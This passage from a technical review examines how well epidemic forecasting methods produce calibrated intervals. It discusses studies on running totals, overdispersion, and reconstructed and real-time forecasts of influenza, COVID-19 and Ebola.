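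The result applies only to outbreaks like the simulated ones. Suppose every outbreak comes from an SEIR model, which extends the SIR model with a state for people who are infected but not yet infectious. Good coverage then shows that the method works if the SEIR model is true, but not that people in a real town mix or react as the model assumes. Poor coverage is more informative, because a method that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in a real outbreak.

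Coverage for R is also easy to confuse with coverage for future counts. In the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, the standard error of R was 0.6. If a faulty method gave an eighth of that, its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true R only 19% of the time, by the normal approximation. Its 95% prediction intervals for the next generation would still contain the count about 82% of the time, because they include the full process noise.

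### Running totals

A common way to estimate R early in an epidemic is to fit a deterministic curve to the running total of cases. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested the resulting intervals for R. They simulated 39-week outbreaks from a stochastic SEIR model, 500 at each of three levels of reporting noise. They fitted the deterministic version of the model to each outbreak twice, once to the weekly counts and once to the running totals.

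Estimates of R from weekly counts and from running totals were both about right on average, because the two series grow at the same exponential rate at first. But the nominal 99% intervals from running totals were much narrower than those from weekly counts, and contained the true R only about 25% of the time. If the estimates were roughly normal and unbiased, these intervals were about an eighth as wide as they should have been.

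The fitting method assumes that the errors in different data points are independent, which is false for running totals. Suppose a health office mistakenly adds one case to the first week of an outbreak with weekly counts of 2, 3 and 6. Only the first weekly count is wrong, but all three running totals are too high by one, at 3, 6 and 12 instead of 2, 5 and 11. If the weekly errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals for weeks 9 and 10 have a correlation of 0.95, yet the method treats them as independent.

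King and colleagues give three reasons why the approach is overconfident:

- Ignoring the dependence between errors makes R look more certain than it is.
- Running totals form a smooth curve, so the method greatly underestimates the reporting noise. With weekly counts, it recovered the true noise level.
- A deterministic model has no process noise, so its forecast range widens too slowly as the horizon grows.

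The last problem affects forecasts, and the 25% figure doesn't measure it. King and colleagues illustrate it with weekly Ebola reports from Sierra Leone, from June 2014 to about the end of September. They compared the 95% forecast range of a deterministic model fitted to running totals with that of a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts. The stochastic model's range was much wider and grew with the forecast horizon. Because the forecasts differed in both model and data, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference in width. They also didn't score either range against later cases, so the wider range isn't necessarily the right one.

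They checked whether the stochastic model fitted the past data. For each country and for the region as a whole, they simulated 500 epidemics from the fitted model and calculated the correlation between each week's count and the next week's. The real counts in Guinea, Liberia and the whole region were smoother than those in almost all the simulations. The model for Sierra Leone passed this check but did worse on stricter ones. A likely explanation is that Ebola spread through scattered local hotspots, whereas the model assumes that everyone mixes evenly.

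King and colleagues recommend four principles:

1. Fit models to raw counts whenever possible, and never to running totals.
2. If a model has to violate an assumption, such as independent errors, check carefully how this affects the results.
3. Avoid forecasts from deterministic models, which can't convey uncertainty accurately.
4. Prefer stochastic models in most circumstances, and compare their simulations with the actual data.

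Published Ebola estimates show the same difference in width. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 studies and found 16 estimates of R for single countries that came with 95% intervals. The median interval for the 11 models fitted to running totals was about a seventh as wide (85% narrower) as for the 5 fitted to separate counts, usually weekly ones. This is close to the eighth implied by the simulations, but the match may be partly luck, since the models differed in other ways. The intervals' coverage can't be measured because the true values of R are unknown.

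### Mistaking process noise for reporting noise

Using weekly counts doesn't solve the problem if the fitted curve is still deterministic. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, tested intervals for another parameter, the exponential growth rate. The simulated SEIR epidemics had a population of 10,000, ten initial infections and an R of 1.5. Ma fitted the weekly cases with a logistic curve, in which growth slows in a fixed way as the epidemic approaches its final size, and a Richards curve, which has an extra parameter for how sharply growth slows. Both fits assumed independent Poisson variation around the curve.

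In 400 simulated epidemics, the intervals from the logistic curve contained the true growth rate 43% of the time and those from the Richards curve 65%. Ma doesn't state the interval level beside these results, but it appears to be the usual 95%. Ma attributes the low coverage to treating process noise as observation noise. Overcounting cases one week doesn't affect the next week's count, but extra infections that occur by chance cause more infections in later weeks. A model with only observation noise fits those later cases with a higher growth rate.

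The curves may also be part of the problem. Neither exactly solves the SEIR model, so the estimated growth rate could be slightly wrong even without noise. Ma also gives slightly different values for the true weekly rate, 0.547 in one place and 0.537 in the coverage test, while the model's parameters imply 0.548.

Coverage should improve when the health office misses most cases, because most of the variance is then observation noise. Ma gives the example of the 1918 influenza pandemic, in which deaths were about 2% of cases. If R is known and offspring are Poisson, process noise makes up only 2% of the variance in the next generation's deaths, so ignoring it does little harm to a forecast one generation ahead. In a small outbreak where investigators find nearly every case, almost all the variance is process noise.

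Ma also derives a method for that situation, in which the expected count each week is the previous week's actual count multiplied by a growth factor, as in a branching process. The coverage test doesn't include this method.

### Poisson intervals for overdispersed counts

The method that Němcová and colleagues examined also bases each day's expected count on actual earlier counts, which avoids the problem with a deterministic curve, but it still assumes Poisson variation. To isolate the effect of this assumption on intervals for R, they simulated outbreaks in which the method's other assumptions held, including a constant R.

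The simulation study included 1,000 outbreaks for each of four scenarios, with R equal to 1.5 or 2.5 and a variance of 1.5 or 6 times the mean. Each outbreak started with the same 14 days of data, averaging 5.5 cases a day, and continued for 28 simulated days. On average, people developed symptoms 7.5 days after the person who infected them. R was estimated from either 7 or 14 days of counts near the end.

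With R equal to 1.5, nominal 90% Poisson intervals contained the true value 82% of the time under mild overdispersion and 50% under strong overdispersion. Theory predicts both figures. With $\phi$ again the ratio of the variance to the mean, the coverage of a Poisson interval with stated probability $1-\alpha$ is

$$1-2\,\Phi\!\left[\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)}{\sqrt\phi}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a 90% interval, $\Phi^{-1}(0.05)$ is −1.645. Dividing by $\sqrt6$ gives −0.67, which leaves 25% of the probability in each tail and 50% inside the interval. For SARS-like superspreading in the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, where $\phi$ was 12.25, the formula gives a coverage of only 36%.

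The number of cases doesn't appear in this formula, so for a given $\phi$, a larger outbreak produces narrower intervals with equally poor coverage. Němcová and colleagues found similar results when they started the outbreaks at around 100 cases a day.

The three corrections tested all brought coverage close to the stated level, even when they assumed the wrong relationship between the mean and the variance. Quasi-Poisson regression estimates $\phi$ from the data and multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt\phi$, while the other two use versions of the negative binomial distribution. All three also worked reasonably well on outbreaks simulated from a branching process with superspreading. Forecasters have a reason to prefer the negative binomial versions, because quasi-Poisson regression doesn't specify a full probability distribution and so can't generate future counts.

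The corrected intervals still contained the true R slightly too rarely when overdispersion was strong and the stated level was high. The shortfall was larger with 7 days of data than with 14, because a few counts give a poor estimate of their variance. As a rough guide to the size of this effect, when errors are normal, a 95% interval that uses the standard multiplier of 1.96 has a coverage of about 90% if the spread is estimated from 7 observations and about 93% if it is estimated from 14.

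In 18.7% of the runs, the fitting algorithm for the negative binomial models failed, and Němcová and colleagues used the Poisson model instead. Nearly all of these failures occurred when overdispersion was mild, where the Poisson model does less harm.

The correction can change the conclusion about a real outbreak. For Ebola in Guinea in 2014 and 2015, the Poisson intervals rarely included an R of 1, which implied high confidence that the outbreak was growing or shrinking, while the quasi-Poisson intervals often included 1. As in the Ebola survey, the true R is unknown, so this comparison shows only the difference in width.

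The studies' coverage figures are hard to compare because their intervals had different stated levels. The last column of this table converts each figure into the ratio of the interval's width to the correct width, assuming that the estimates are normal and unbiased.

| Test | Parameter | Stated level | Coverage | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues, running totals | R | 99% | about 25% | 12% |
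| Ma, logistic curve | Growth rate | 95% | 43% | 29% |
| Němcová and colleagues, strong overdispersion | R | 90% | 50% | 41% |
| Ma, Richards curve | Growth rate | 95% | 65% | 48% |
| Němcová and colleagues, mild overdispersion | R | 90% | 82% | 82% |

### Intervals from 11, 7 and 3 data points

Even a suitable method needs enough data to produce a narrow interval. Efstathiadis (2022) shows this with a particle filter in an undergraduate thesis, *Stochastic Epidemic Modelling*. The filter simulates many copies of an outbreak and, at each new observation, mostly keeps the copies that match it. The share that matches indicates how well a given set of parameters explains the data.

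The simulated outbreak had 4,820 people, with 20 infected at the start. The transmission rate $\beta$ was 2 and the recovery rate $\gamma$ was 1. The method received slightly noisy counts of susceptible, infected and recovered people at 15 time points, and then at only the first 11, 7 or 3.

| Data points | 95% credible interval for $\beta$ | Mean estimate of $\beta$ | Mean estimate of $\gamma$ |
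|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.88 to 2.08 | 1.97 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 1.44 to 2.50 | 1.95 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 1.48 to 3.33 | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.07 to 36.9 | 16.0 | 12.9 |

All four intervals contain the true value of 2, but a single outbreak can't show how often they would. The 15-point analysis also used much longer computer runs than the others, which may explain some of the difference in width.

Three points leave $\beta$ almost undetermined because early growth depends mainly on $\beta-\gamma$. An infection that spreads quickly but lasts a short time can start much like one that spreads slowly and lasts longer. The difference between the mean estimates of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is 0.99 with 11 points and 1.13 with 7, both close to the true value of 1. With 3 points it is 3.1, too high but much less so than the estimate of $\beta$. Errors in $\beta$ and $\gamma$ therefore partly cancel in a forecast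 one or two steps ahead, but not in a forecast of the peak.

A forecaster who knew from other studies how long people stay infectious could rule out most of the range from 1.07 to 36.9. But health offices rarely have nearly exact counts of all three groups, so real data would often leave even more uncertainty.

### Testing intervals for future counts

In *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data*, Li, Dushoff and Bolker (2018) tested intervals for parameters and future counts using an extended Reed-Frost model, in which people can stay infectious for up to five time steps and the health office records only some infections. Infection and reporting each follow a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose probability varies at random. They simulated 100 outbreaks of 15 steps, fitted several models to the first 10 steps, and forecast the total number of cases in the last 5.

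Each simulated outbreak had its own parameters, drawn from the same prior distribution that the fitted models used. Giving every outbreak the same parameters, near the centre of the prior, would have made the coverage look better than it was. Drawing from the prior makes the test fair, but it also guarantees that the models' prior is right, which nobody can be sure of for a new disease.

When the fitted model used a beta-binomial distribution for transmission, nominal 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage for both forecasts and parameters. Forecast coverage fell to about 80% when the model used a negative binomial. Models with overdispersion only in reporting had about 80% coverage for most parameters, and models with no overdispersion had low coverage throughout.

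Even the models without overdispersion included process noise, because they drew new infections from a binomial or Poisson distribution. Process noise alone is therefore not enough if transmission varies more than the model allows. With 100 outbreaks, observed coverage for a method with 90% true coverage would usually fall between 84% and 96%, so a result of 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences from 90% could be.

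Zimmer, Yaesoubi and Cohen (2017), in *A Likelihood Approach for Real-Time Calibration of Stochastic Compartmental Epidemic Models*, tested parameter estimates and forecasts made from weekly diagnoses as an outbreak unfolded. Their method starts each week from the most likely numbers of susceptible and infected people and uses a normal distribution to approximate what could happen by the following week. It then uses the new count to update these numbers and the parameters.

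One study compared a new method with a particle filter, an ensemble Kalman filter and a method that treats weekly counts as independent Poisson observations. It used nine scenarios, with populations from 1,000 to 100,000 and 50 simulated outbreaks per scenario, each starting with one infected person. The forecasts covered diagnoses in the next week, diagnoses three weeks ahead, total diagnoses over three weeks and the final size of the epidemic. In most cases, the new method did at least as well as the other three. The independent Poisson method's estimates of R became worse as data accumulated, probably because an outbreak that peaks early or late by chance keeps moving away from the average path.

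Zimmer and colleagues measured forecast accuracy rather than interval coverage. Their score is the average percentage difference between the predicted and true values, weighted by the predictive probabilities. They chose it because it accounts for a forecast's spread, but it can reward overconfidence. Suppose next week's count is equally likely to be 5 or 10. A forecaster who reports these probabilities has an average error of 37.5%, while one who predicts 5 with certainty has an average error of 25%. The method with the lowest error could therefore produce intervals that are too narrow.

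Zimmer and colleagues also kept only outbreaks that peaked 10 to 20 weeks after take-off, to exclude slow, simmering transmission. This removes outbreaks that die out or grow slowly, which cause much of the uncertainty in an early forecast. They note that their model is very simple, leaves out unknown under-reporting and keeps its parameters constant.

### The same models on simulated and real data

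Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, tested prediction intervals on both simulated epidemics and London's first wave of COVID-19. One of their models was a chain binomial with 16 age groups. The other was a neural network trained to follow the corresponding differential equations. They updated both every week and forecast one to four weeks ahead, and compared them with a baseline that repeated the last known value. These are the coverages of the 90% intervals:

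| Model | Simulated, R = 1.5 | Simulated, R = 2 | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain binomial | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Neural network | 55% | 32% | 39% |
| Last known value | 58% | 59% | 79% |

The chain binomial's perfect score on the simulated data is less impressive than it looks. Its 50% intervals contained 81% and 96% of the counts, so its forecasts were much too wide. Each scenario also had only one series of counts, so all the forecasts in it shared the same random errors. And the epidemics began with 1,000 infected people and followed a deterministic curve with reporting noise added, so they didn't test how well the model accounts for chance in the first few infections.

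The London forecasts were of weekly deaths, and neither model allowed for interventions or changes in behaviour. After the first round of forecasts, both models predicted too many deaths during the growth phase and around the peak, by a factor of about two one week ahead and four to seven three or four weeks ahead. The chain binomial's weighted interval score (lower is better) was almost four times the baseline's.

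Chretien and colleagues found that 18 of 22 Ebola models that assumed no further response measures overestimated the number of cases. The average percentage error rose by 29% for each additional week of forecast horizon. The error was 90% lower for forecasts that limited growth in some way, for example by letting transmission decline over time. Simulations with a constant R can't reveal this overestimation, because transmission in them never falls in response to the epidemic.

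## Forecasts reconstructed after real outbreaks

Real epidemics include the changes in behaviour and policy that a simulation with a constant R leaves out. To test a method on a finished epidemic, a researcher hides all records after an early date, makes a forecast from the rest and compares it with the hidden counts. Penn and colleagues did this for SARS in Hong Kong, forecasting from day 60. The researcher can repeat the test from several dates and on other past epidemics.

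### Advantages that a real forecaster lacks

A researcher who knows how an epidemic ended can choose a model that suits it. *Modeling the influences of climate conditions on measles transmission in China* used data from 2005 to 2007 to forecast measles in 2008 with three versions of one model. One version described the seasons with a sine curve and the other two used climate data. In the study's example, their 95% intervals contained 100%, 75% and 67% of the observed values. The study reports all three results, but publishing only the first would make the method look infallible, even though a forecaster at the end of 2007 could not have known which version would do best.

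Reconstructed forecasts also use better data than forecasters had at the time. Singapore's SARS records from 2003, for example, list cases by the date when symptoms began. Someone who fell ill on day 15 may have reached a doctor days later, so a forecaster on day 15 would have seen fewer recent cases than the finished records contain. Boudreau and St-Onge avoided this problem in their influenza forecast for California by fitting the model to hospital admissions as reported on 30 November 2024. They compared the forecast with the December figures as they stood in April 2026.

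Researchers also tend to pick outbreaks that grew, which can make a good forecaster look overconfident. For example, with 3 current cases, R equal to 2 and strong superspreading ($k=0.1$), 71% of outbreaks die out. A correct 95% interval for the number of cases in the next generation starts at 0 and leaves about 2.5% of outbreaks above its upper limit. Nearly all of these outbreaks survive, so they make up about 8% of the survivors. If the test includes only survivors, coverage is about 92%.

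In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) call real-time forecasting in shared hubs the gold standard for evaluation, although they too tested their method mainly on past data.

### A two-parameter model of influenza in Japan

Nishiura reconstructed forecasts of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan with a model derived from the chain binomial. The data are 45 weekly totals, numbered from 0, starting in the week ending 5 July 2009 and peaking in week 21. Health officials estimated these totals by scaling up reports from a random sample of 4,800 hospitals. The model does not account for reporting delays, public health measures or differences between groups of people.

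Binomial probabilities are awkward to compute for a whole country, so Nishiura replaced the binomial with a Poisson distribution with mean $A_kC_k$, where $C_k$ is the number of cases in week $k$ and $A_k$ is a growth factor.

A week contains more than two generations of influenza, so the growth factor can't simply equal R. Nishiura assumed exponential growth at a rate $r_k$ within each week, and a fixed generation time $T_g$ of 2.7 days. If $R_i$ is the initial reproduction number, $S_0$ the number of people susceptible at the start and $S_{k-1}$ the number still susceptible at the end of the previous week, then

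$$r_k=\frac{1}{T_g}\ln\!\left(R_i\,\frac{S_{k-1}}{S_0}\right),\qquad A_k=e^{7r_k}\;\frac{r_k}{r_{k+1}}\;\frac{e^{7r_{k+1}}-1}{e^{7r_k}-1}$$

If the growth rate is the same in both weeks, $A_k$ reduces to $e^{7r}$, or $R^{7/2.7}$. An R of 1.14 then means cases grow by 40% a week. As people catch the disease, $S_{k-1}/S_0$ falls and growth slows. The forecaster must estimate only two numbers, $R_i$ and $S_0$.

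### An interval built from extremes

To include parameter uncertainty, Nishiura calculated a 95% confidence interval for each parameter. He then drew 1,000 pairs of values uniformly from these two intervals. For each pair, he found the 95% limits of future counts by summing over all possible paths, as in the two-generation calculation for 3 cases. He used the lowest of the 1,000 lower limits and the highest of the 1,000 upper limits as the ends of the prediction interval.

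This procedure does not ensure 95% coverage. The extremes depend on the least plausible values in each range, and more draws can only widen the interval. Drawing the two parameters separately also produces combinations that fit the data badly. Nishiura concedes that "forecast region" may be a better name.

In the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, the rough confidence interval for R was 0.6 to 3.0. Nishiura's procedure takes the lower limit from a Poisson distribution with mean 3.6 and the upper limit from one with mean 18, which gives an interval of 0 to 27. Averaging over the plausible values of R gives an interval of 3 to 22, and under that averaged distribution the range from 0 to 27 has a probability of 99.7%. If the model is wrong, however, even an interval as wide as 0 to 27 may miss the outcome.

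### Forecasts at weeks 15, 18, 21 and 24

The table gives Nishiura's estimates at each forecast date and from the complete data. The errors appear to be in units of 100,000 cases a week.

| Data up to | $R_i$ (95% confidence interval) | Estimate of $S_0$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 15 | 1.14 (0.88 to 1.40) | 11.3 billion | 663 |
| Week 18 | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.28) | 39.1 million | 1.9 |
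| Week 21 | 1.15 (1.07 to 1.21) | 75.4 million | 0.6 |
| Week 24 | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.20) | 71.6 million | 0.6 |
| Week 44 | 1.13 (1.09 to 1.18) | 83.4 million | 0.5 |

At week 15, the estimated number of susceptible people was more than 90 times Japan's population of about 120 million. The best-fitting parameters gave a forecast of 230 to 283 million cases in the peak week, about twice the population. The interval was too broad to use. Uncertainty about R alone would have made it very wide. Cases fall by 28% a week if R is 0.88 and more than double if R is 1.40. Over the six weeks to the peak, ignoring the falling number of susceptible people, cases would drop by 86% at the lower R and multiply by almost 190 at the higher one.

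The forecast from week 18 had roughly the right shape but was too low. It predicted a peak of 1.2 to 1.9 million cases a week. Nishiura's final-size formula, applied to that week's estimates, gives a total of about 11 million cases, compared with the 20.3 million recorded.

All later observations fell inside the intervals issued at weeks 21 and 24. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it sounds. Even if the 23 weeks after week 21 were independent, intervals with exactly 95% coverage would contain all of them 31% of the time, and wider intervals would do so more often. The two forecasts were also checked against 20 of the same observations. And a forecaster in late November 2009 couldn't have been sure that week 21 was the peak, which makes it hard to follow a rule of trusting forecasts from the peak onwards.

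The mean absolute error also makes the later forecasts look more accurate than they were. Nishiura averaged it over 44 weeks, including those used to fit the model. By week 24, the weeks used for fitting made up more than half of the 44.

### Many cases but few informative weeks

Japan recorded an average of about 450,000 cases a week. A Poisson count of that size has a standard deviation equal to 0.15% of its mean, so random variation in transmission was negligible. Forecasting was hard at week 15 because growth had not yet slowed enough to show how many people were susceptible.

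Suppose a million people have caught the disease. If 100 million were susceptible at the start, 99% of them still are. If 10 billion were, 99.99% still are. The weekly growth factors differ by about 2.5%, which ordinary reporting errors can easily hide. Which starting population the model assumes barely affects next week's forecast but greatly affects the forecast of the peak.

Gibson and colleagues ran into the same problem with a different method. They multiply an ordinary statistical forecast by a factor that falls as predicted cases accumulate, to mimic the depletion of susceptible people. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated strength of this effect stayed at zero until growth began to slow, so the adjusted forecast was identical to the original until then. The method helped in the second wave, when the data already included a peak.

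Information from outside the case counts helped more in Japan. When Nishiura capped the susceptible population at 120 million, the error of the week 15 forecast fell from 663 to 2.96. The error fell to 1.26 when he fixed the susceptible population at 83.4 million, but that figure came from the complete data. Any forecaster could have used the cap in October 2009, although it allows for everyone in Japan being susceptible. Even with the cap, the average error was about 300,000 cases a week, two thirds of the average weekly count.

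The published confidence interval for R, 1.09 to 1.18, is also too wide for the Poisson assumption. With 20 million cases, the interval should be at most a few thousandths wide, and a few hundred cases would give roughly the published width. Nishiura lists cases in units of 100,000, for a total of 203 units, so the calculation probably treated each unit as one case. The resulting intervals are more believable than narrower ones would be, because real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, as Němcová and colleagues found. But their width then depends on the choice of unit instead of on how much the counts varied.

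### Growth curves for eight epidemics

Other reconstructions cover more outbreaks but don't use transition models. Chowell and Luo (2021), in *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*, fitted three growth curves to eight epidemics. A growth curve describes the shape of an epidemic without modelling who infects whom. The Gompertz curve, for example, is

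$$\frac{dC}{dt}=r\,C\,e^{-bt}$$

where $C$ is the running total of cases, $r$ is the initial growth rate and $b$ determines how quickly growth slows. Chowell and Luo fitted the curves to daily new cases, which avoids the correlated errors of running totals.

They combined the curves in two ways, averaging and switching, and gave more weight to curves that fitted the past data better. Both methods generate artificial data sets, refit the curves to each one and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting forecasts. The averaging method draws each day's artificial count from a Poisson distribution around the weighted average of the curves. The switching method picks one curve at random each day and draws the count around that curve.

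Switching makes the artificial data more variable than averaging does when the curves differ. If two equally weighted curves give 10 and 30 cases for a day, both methods produce a mean of 20. The variance is 20 with averaging and 120 with switching, because the difference between the curves adds 100. The refitted curves then vary more, which widens the interval.

None of the three curves fitted the simulated epidemics with changing transmission well. In 20-day forecasts of these epidemics, the switching method's 95% intervals contained 95.2% of counts, compared with 61.9% for the averaging method. Switching also had the best coverage in seven of the eight real epidemics, including SARS in Singapore and the 2017 plague outbreak in Madagascar. The exception was Zika in Colombia, where a single curve did slightly better.

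These results are little evidence of how well the earliest forecasts performed. Chowell and Luo averaged coverage over all forecast dates, from day 15 to day 45 in Singapore and from day 8 to day 30 in Madagascar, so good coverage after the peak could hide failures in the first week or two. The extra width comes from disagreement between the three curves rather than from chance in transmission. If all three fit a short series equally well and give similar forecasts, the interval will be narrow however few people are infected.

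### Coverage at the earliest dates

In *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025) report coverage separately for each forecast date. They fitted deterministic versions of the SEIR model, so their forecasts also lack process noise. They compared least squares, a frequentist method, with Bayesian estimation under two sets of prior distributions. One set treated all values in a range as equally likely, and the other used normal distributions, which favour values near the mean.

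The next table shows the coverage of their 95% intervals at the first two forecast dates for each epidemic. Each forecast extends 30 days ahead, or six two-week periods for the plague in Bombay.

| Epidemic | Forecast date | Bayesian, uniform priors | Bayesian, normal priors | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | Day 10 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| | Day 15 | 47% | 47% | 43% |
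| Influenza, Cumberland (Maryland), 1918 | Day 10 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| | Day 15 | 57% | 40% | 70% |
| Plague, Bombay, 1896–97 | Period 12 | 17% | 83% | 33% |
| | Period 14 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| COVID-19, Switzerland | Day 30 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| | Day 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Coverage on day 10 was close to 95% in both American cities, but the San Francisco forecasts had an average error of between 1,046 and 1,901 cases a day, in an outbreak that peaked at 2,319 cases a day. The intervals contained the counts because they were extremely wide, much like Nishiura's at week 15. The forecasts made on day 15 were worse, despite five more days of data. Their average error was between 3,032 and 3,909 cases a day, and their intervals contained fewer than half of the counts. On day 25, a week before the peak, all three methods produced intervals that missed every count from the following 30 days.

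Karami and colleagues gave the random error the same standard deviation every day, which probably contributed to this. Under a Poisson distribution, a day with 16 expected cases has a standard deviation of 4 and a day with 1,600 has one of 40, so an error size estimated from the first few days will be too small for later, larger counts. Their least-squares interval, as they describe it, also leaves out the random variation of individual days. Its limits are percentiles of the refitted curves, so it is a confidence interval only for the average path.

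Switzerland had no reported cases for the first 22 days, which left only eight informative days before the first forecast. The Bayesian estimates put the share of infections reported at almost zero, and so predicted almost no cases. Least squares had 90% coverage over the next 30 days, but with an average error of 5,919 cases a day, four times the actual peak. (Karami and colleagues also set the Swiss population at 47 million, more than five times the true figure. This matters little while few people are infected.)

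Karami and colleagues conclude that Bayesian intervals contain the data more often in most cases, which is useful when data are limited. The first forecasts in the table don't support this for the start of an outbreak, because least squares matched or beat both Bayesian versions in three of the four epidemics. In Bombay, changing the priors raised coverage from 17% to 83%, a larger difference than switching between Bayesian and frequentist estimation usually made.

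Their priors also rely on hindsight. For the 1918 epidemics, they based the normal priors partly on later estimates of R between 2 and 3, including some for the same two cities. And each percentage comes from a single forecast, so one bad parameter estimate can put all 30 days outside the interval.

### Recent renewal models

Renewal models are closer to the branching process. They calculate expected new cases as R times a weighted sum of earlier cases, with weights that reflect the generation time. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* explains that such forecasts normally need daily counts and assume that R stays at its latest estimate. Where cases are reported only weekly, the study reconstructs the daily counts. Both this study and the influenza work of Boudreau and St-Onge cover whole US states, so neither tests forecasts from a handful of cases.

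*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports coverage in four age groups for a forecast made on 17 July 2022. The 95% intervals contained 13 of 14 later observations for people aged 25 to 44, 12 for those under 25, and 11 for each of the two older groups. If the observations were independent, intervals with true 95% coverage would contain 11 or fewer of 14 only 3% of the time. But each group's forecasts share one estimate of transmission, so a result this low is more likely than that.

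The study suggests that the forecasts missed because the model held transmission constant from the forecast date onward. Transmission had peaked in June and was still falling on that date, so the model predicted slightly too many cases. A forecaster at the start of an outbreak faces the same difficulty with less data, since they can't tell from a few early counts when people will begin to change their behaviour.

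## Forecasts issued while an outbreak was under way

Forecasters working during an outbreak have late and incomplete case counts, don't know what health officials or the public will do next, and can't choose a model because it fits the eventual outcome. Retrospective forecasts can reproduce only some of these difficulties.

The latest counts matter most to a forecast and are the least complete. Suppose 60% of cases reach the health office within a week of first symptoms, and 10, 14 and 20 people fall ill in three successive weeks. At the end of the third week the office has recorded roughly 10, 14 and 12 cases, so a growing outbreak appears to be shrinking. A forecaster who knows the 60% figure can divide 12 by 0.6 and recover 20. But chance affects how many of the 20 cases are reported within the week, so the corrected count has a standard deviation of 3.7, or 18% of the count. With ten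 times as many cases, the standard deviation would be 6% of the count. Roosa, Tariq and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic*, corrected weekly counts in a similar way and noted that the method works better when counts are moderately large.

Officials also revise their totals. For Ebola in Sierra Leone in 2014, Funk and colleagues had prompt daily reports from the health ministry and a cleaner World Health Organization (WHO) patient database that ran weeks behind. They used the WHO counts up to and including the latest week in which they were at least as high as the ministry's, and the ministry's counts after that.

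A published forecast may change the outcome. In one projection from the summer of 2014, the West African epidemic reached up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The three worst-hit countries eventually reported almost 30,000 cases. Funk and colleagues call the projection a gross overestimate, but also cite the view that it helped to trigger the international response. Its error therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

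### Why small outbreaks leave few scores

Small outbreaks tend to end before anyone has issued many forecasts. *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks* (2026) describes two outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, in Uganda in 2007 and the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2012. Each had fewer than 50 cases in its first 100 days and ended within six months, with totals of 131 and 62 cases. A team forecasting weekly from the first day would have had about 25 forecasts to score, most of them for a handful of cases.

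Forecasting contests take time to organise, so they usually cover seasonal diseases such as influenza and dengue. Organisers set up an Ebola contest in June 2015, but the epidemic was nearly over, so they had to use simulated data.

Evaluators also need the full forecasts, which forecasters often don't keep. Funk's team published weekly forecasts for districts, counties and prefectures in three countries, but kept the predictive distributions only for Western Area in Sierra Leone, which had one of the highest case counts in the region, to save storage space. The forecasts for the smaller districts would have been a better test for low counts, but they can no longer be evaluated in the same way.

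### Ebola in Western Area, Sierra Leone

Funk and colleagues used a stochastic SEIR model in which the transmission rate $\beta_t$ drifts at random:

$$d\log\beta_t=\sigma\,dW_t$$

Here $W_t$ is a continuous random walk and $\sigma$ sets the size of its steps. The logarithm keeps the transmission rate positive. With $\sigma=0.1$ per day, a rate of 1 today has a 95% chance of being between 0.35 and 2.8 four weeks later. The random walk represents all influences on transmission that the data don't record, such as new isolation beds or changes in how families care for the sick.

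In one study, researchers refitted the model each week and kept 5,000 samples, each a plausible combination of parameter values, current numbers of infected people and the current transmission rate. They compared 16 ways of forecasting by running the model forward from every sample. The runs were either stochastic or deterministic and started either at the last data point or one week earlier. The transmission rate could keep drifting, stay at its last value, or stay at its average over the last two weeks or the last three.

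The epidemic lasted 27 weeks and the forecasts began in week 3, so there were $25-m$ forecasts to score at $m$ weeks ahead, or 24 at one week and 21 at four. The next table shows the p-values from a test of whether the randomised PIT values were uniform. Funk and colleagues treated a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration, and 0.01 or less as good evidence of it.

| Start | Transmission rate | Deterministic, 1 week | Deterministic, 2 weeks | Stochastic, 1 week | Stochastic, 2 weeks |
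|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last data point | Keeps drifting | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | Last value | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | Two-week average | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Three-week average | 0.21 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| One week earlier | Keeps drifting | 0.05 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Last value | 0.09 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Two-week average | 0.09 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
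| | Three-week average | 0.03 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

Only two variants, both deterministic, passed the calibration test at both one and two weeks. No variant passed at three weeks, and at four weeks all 16 p-values were below 0.01. Every stochastic variant showed at least some evidence of miscalibration at every horizon. During the epidemic, the team had published one of these stochastic variants, which held the transmission rate at its last value.

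The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. With 24 forecasts whose errors are correlated from week to week, the test could easily have missed a fault, so a p-value of 0.26 does not show that there was none. Picking the best of 16 variants on the same data also overstates how well that variant performs, although the ranking changed little from early in the epidemic onwards. Funk and colleagues say that they would have dropped the published variant if they had scored their forecasts as they went.

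The first scored forecast is dated 24 August 2014, but live publication began on 28 November, so more than half of the one-week forecasts were not public at the time.

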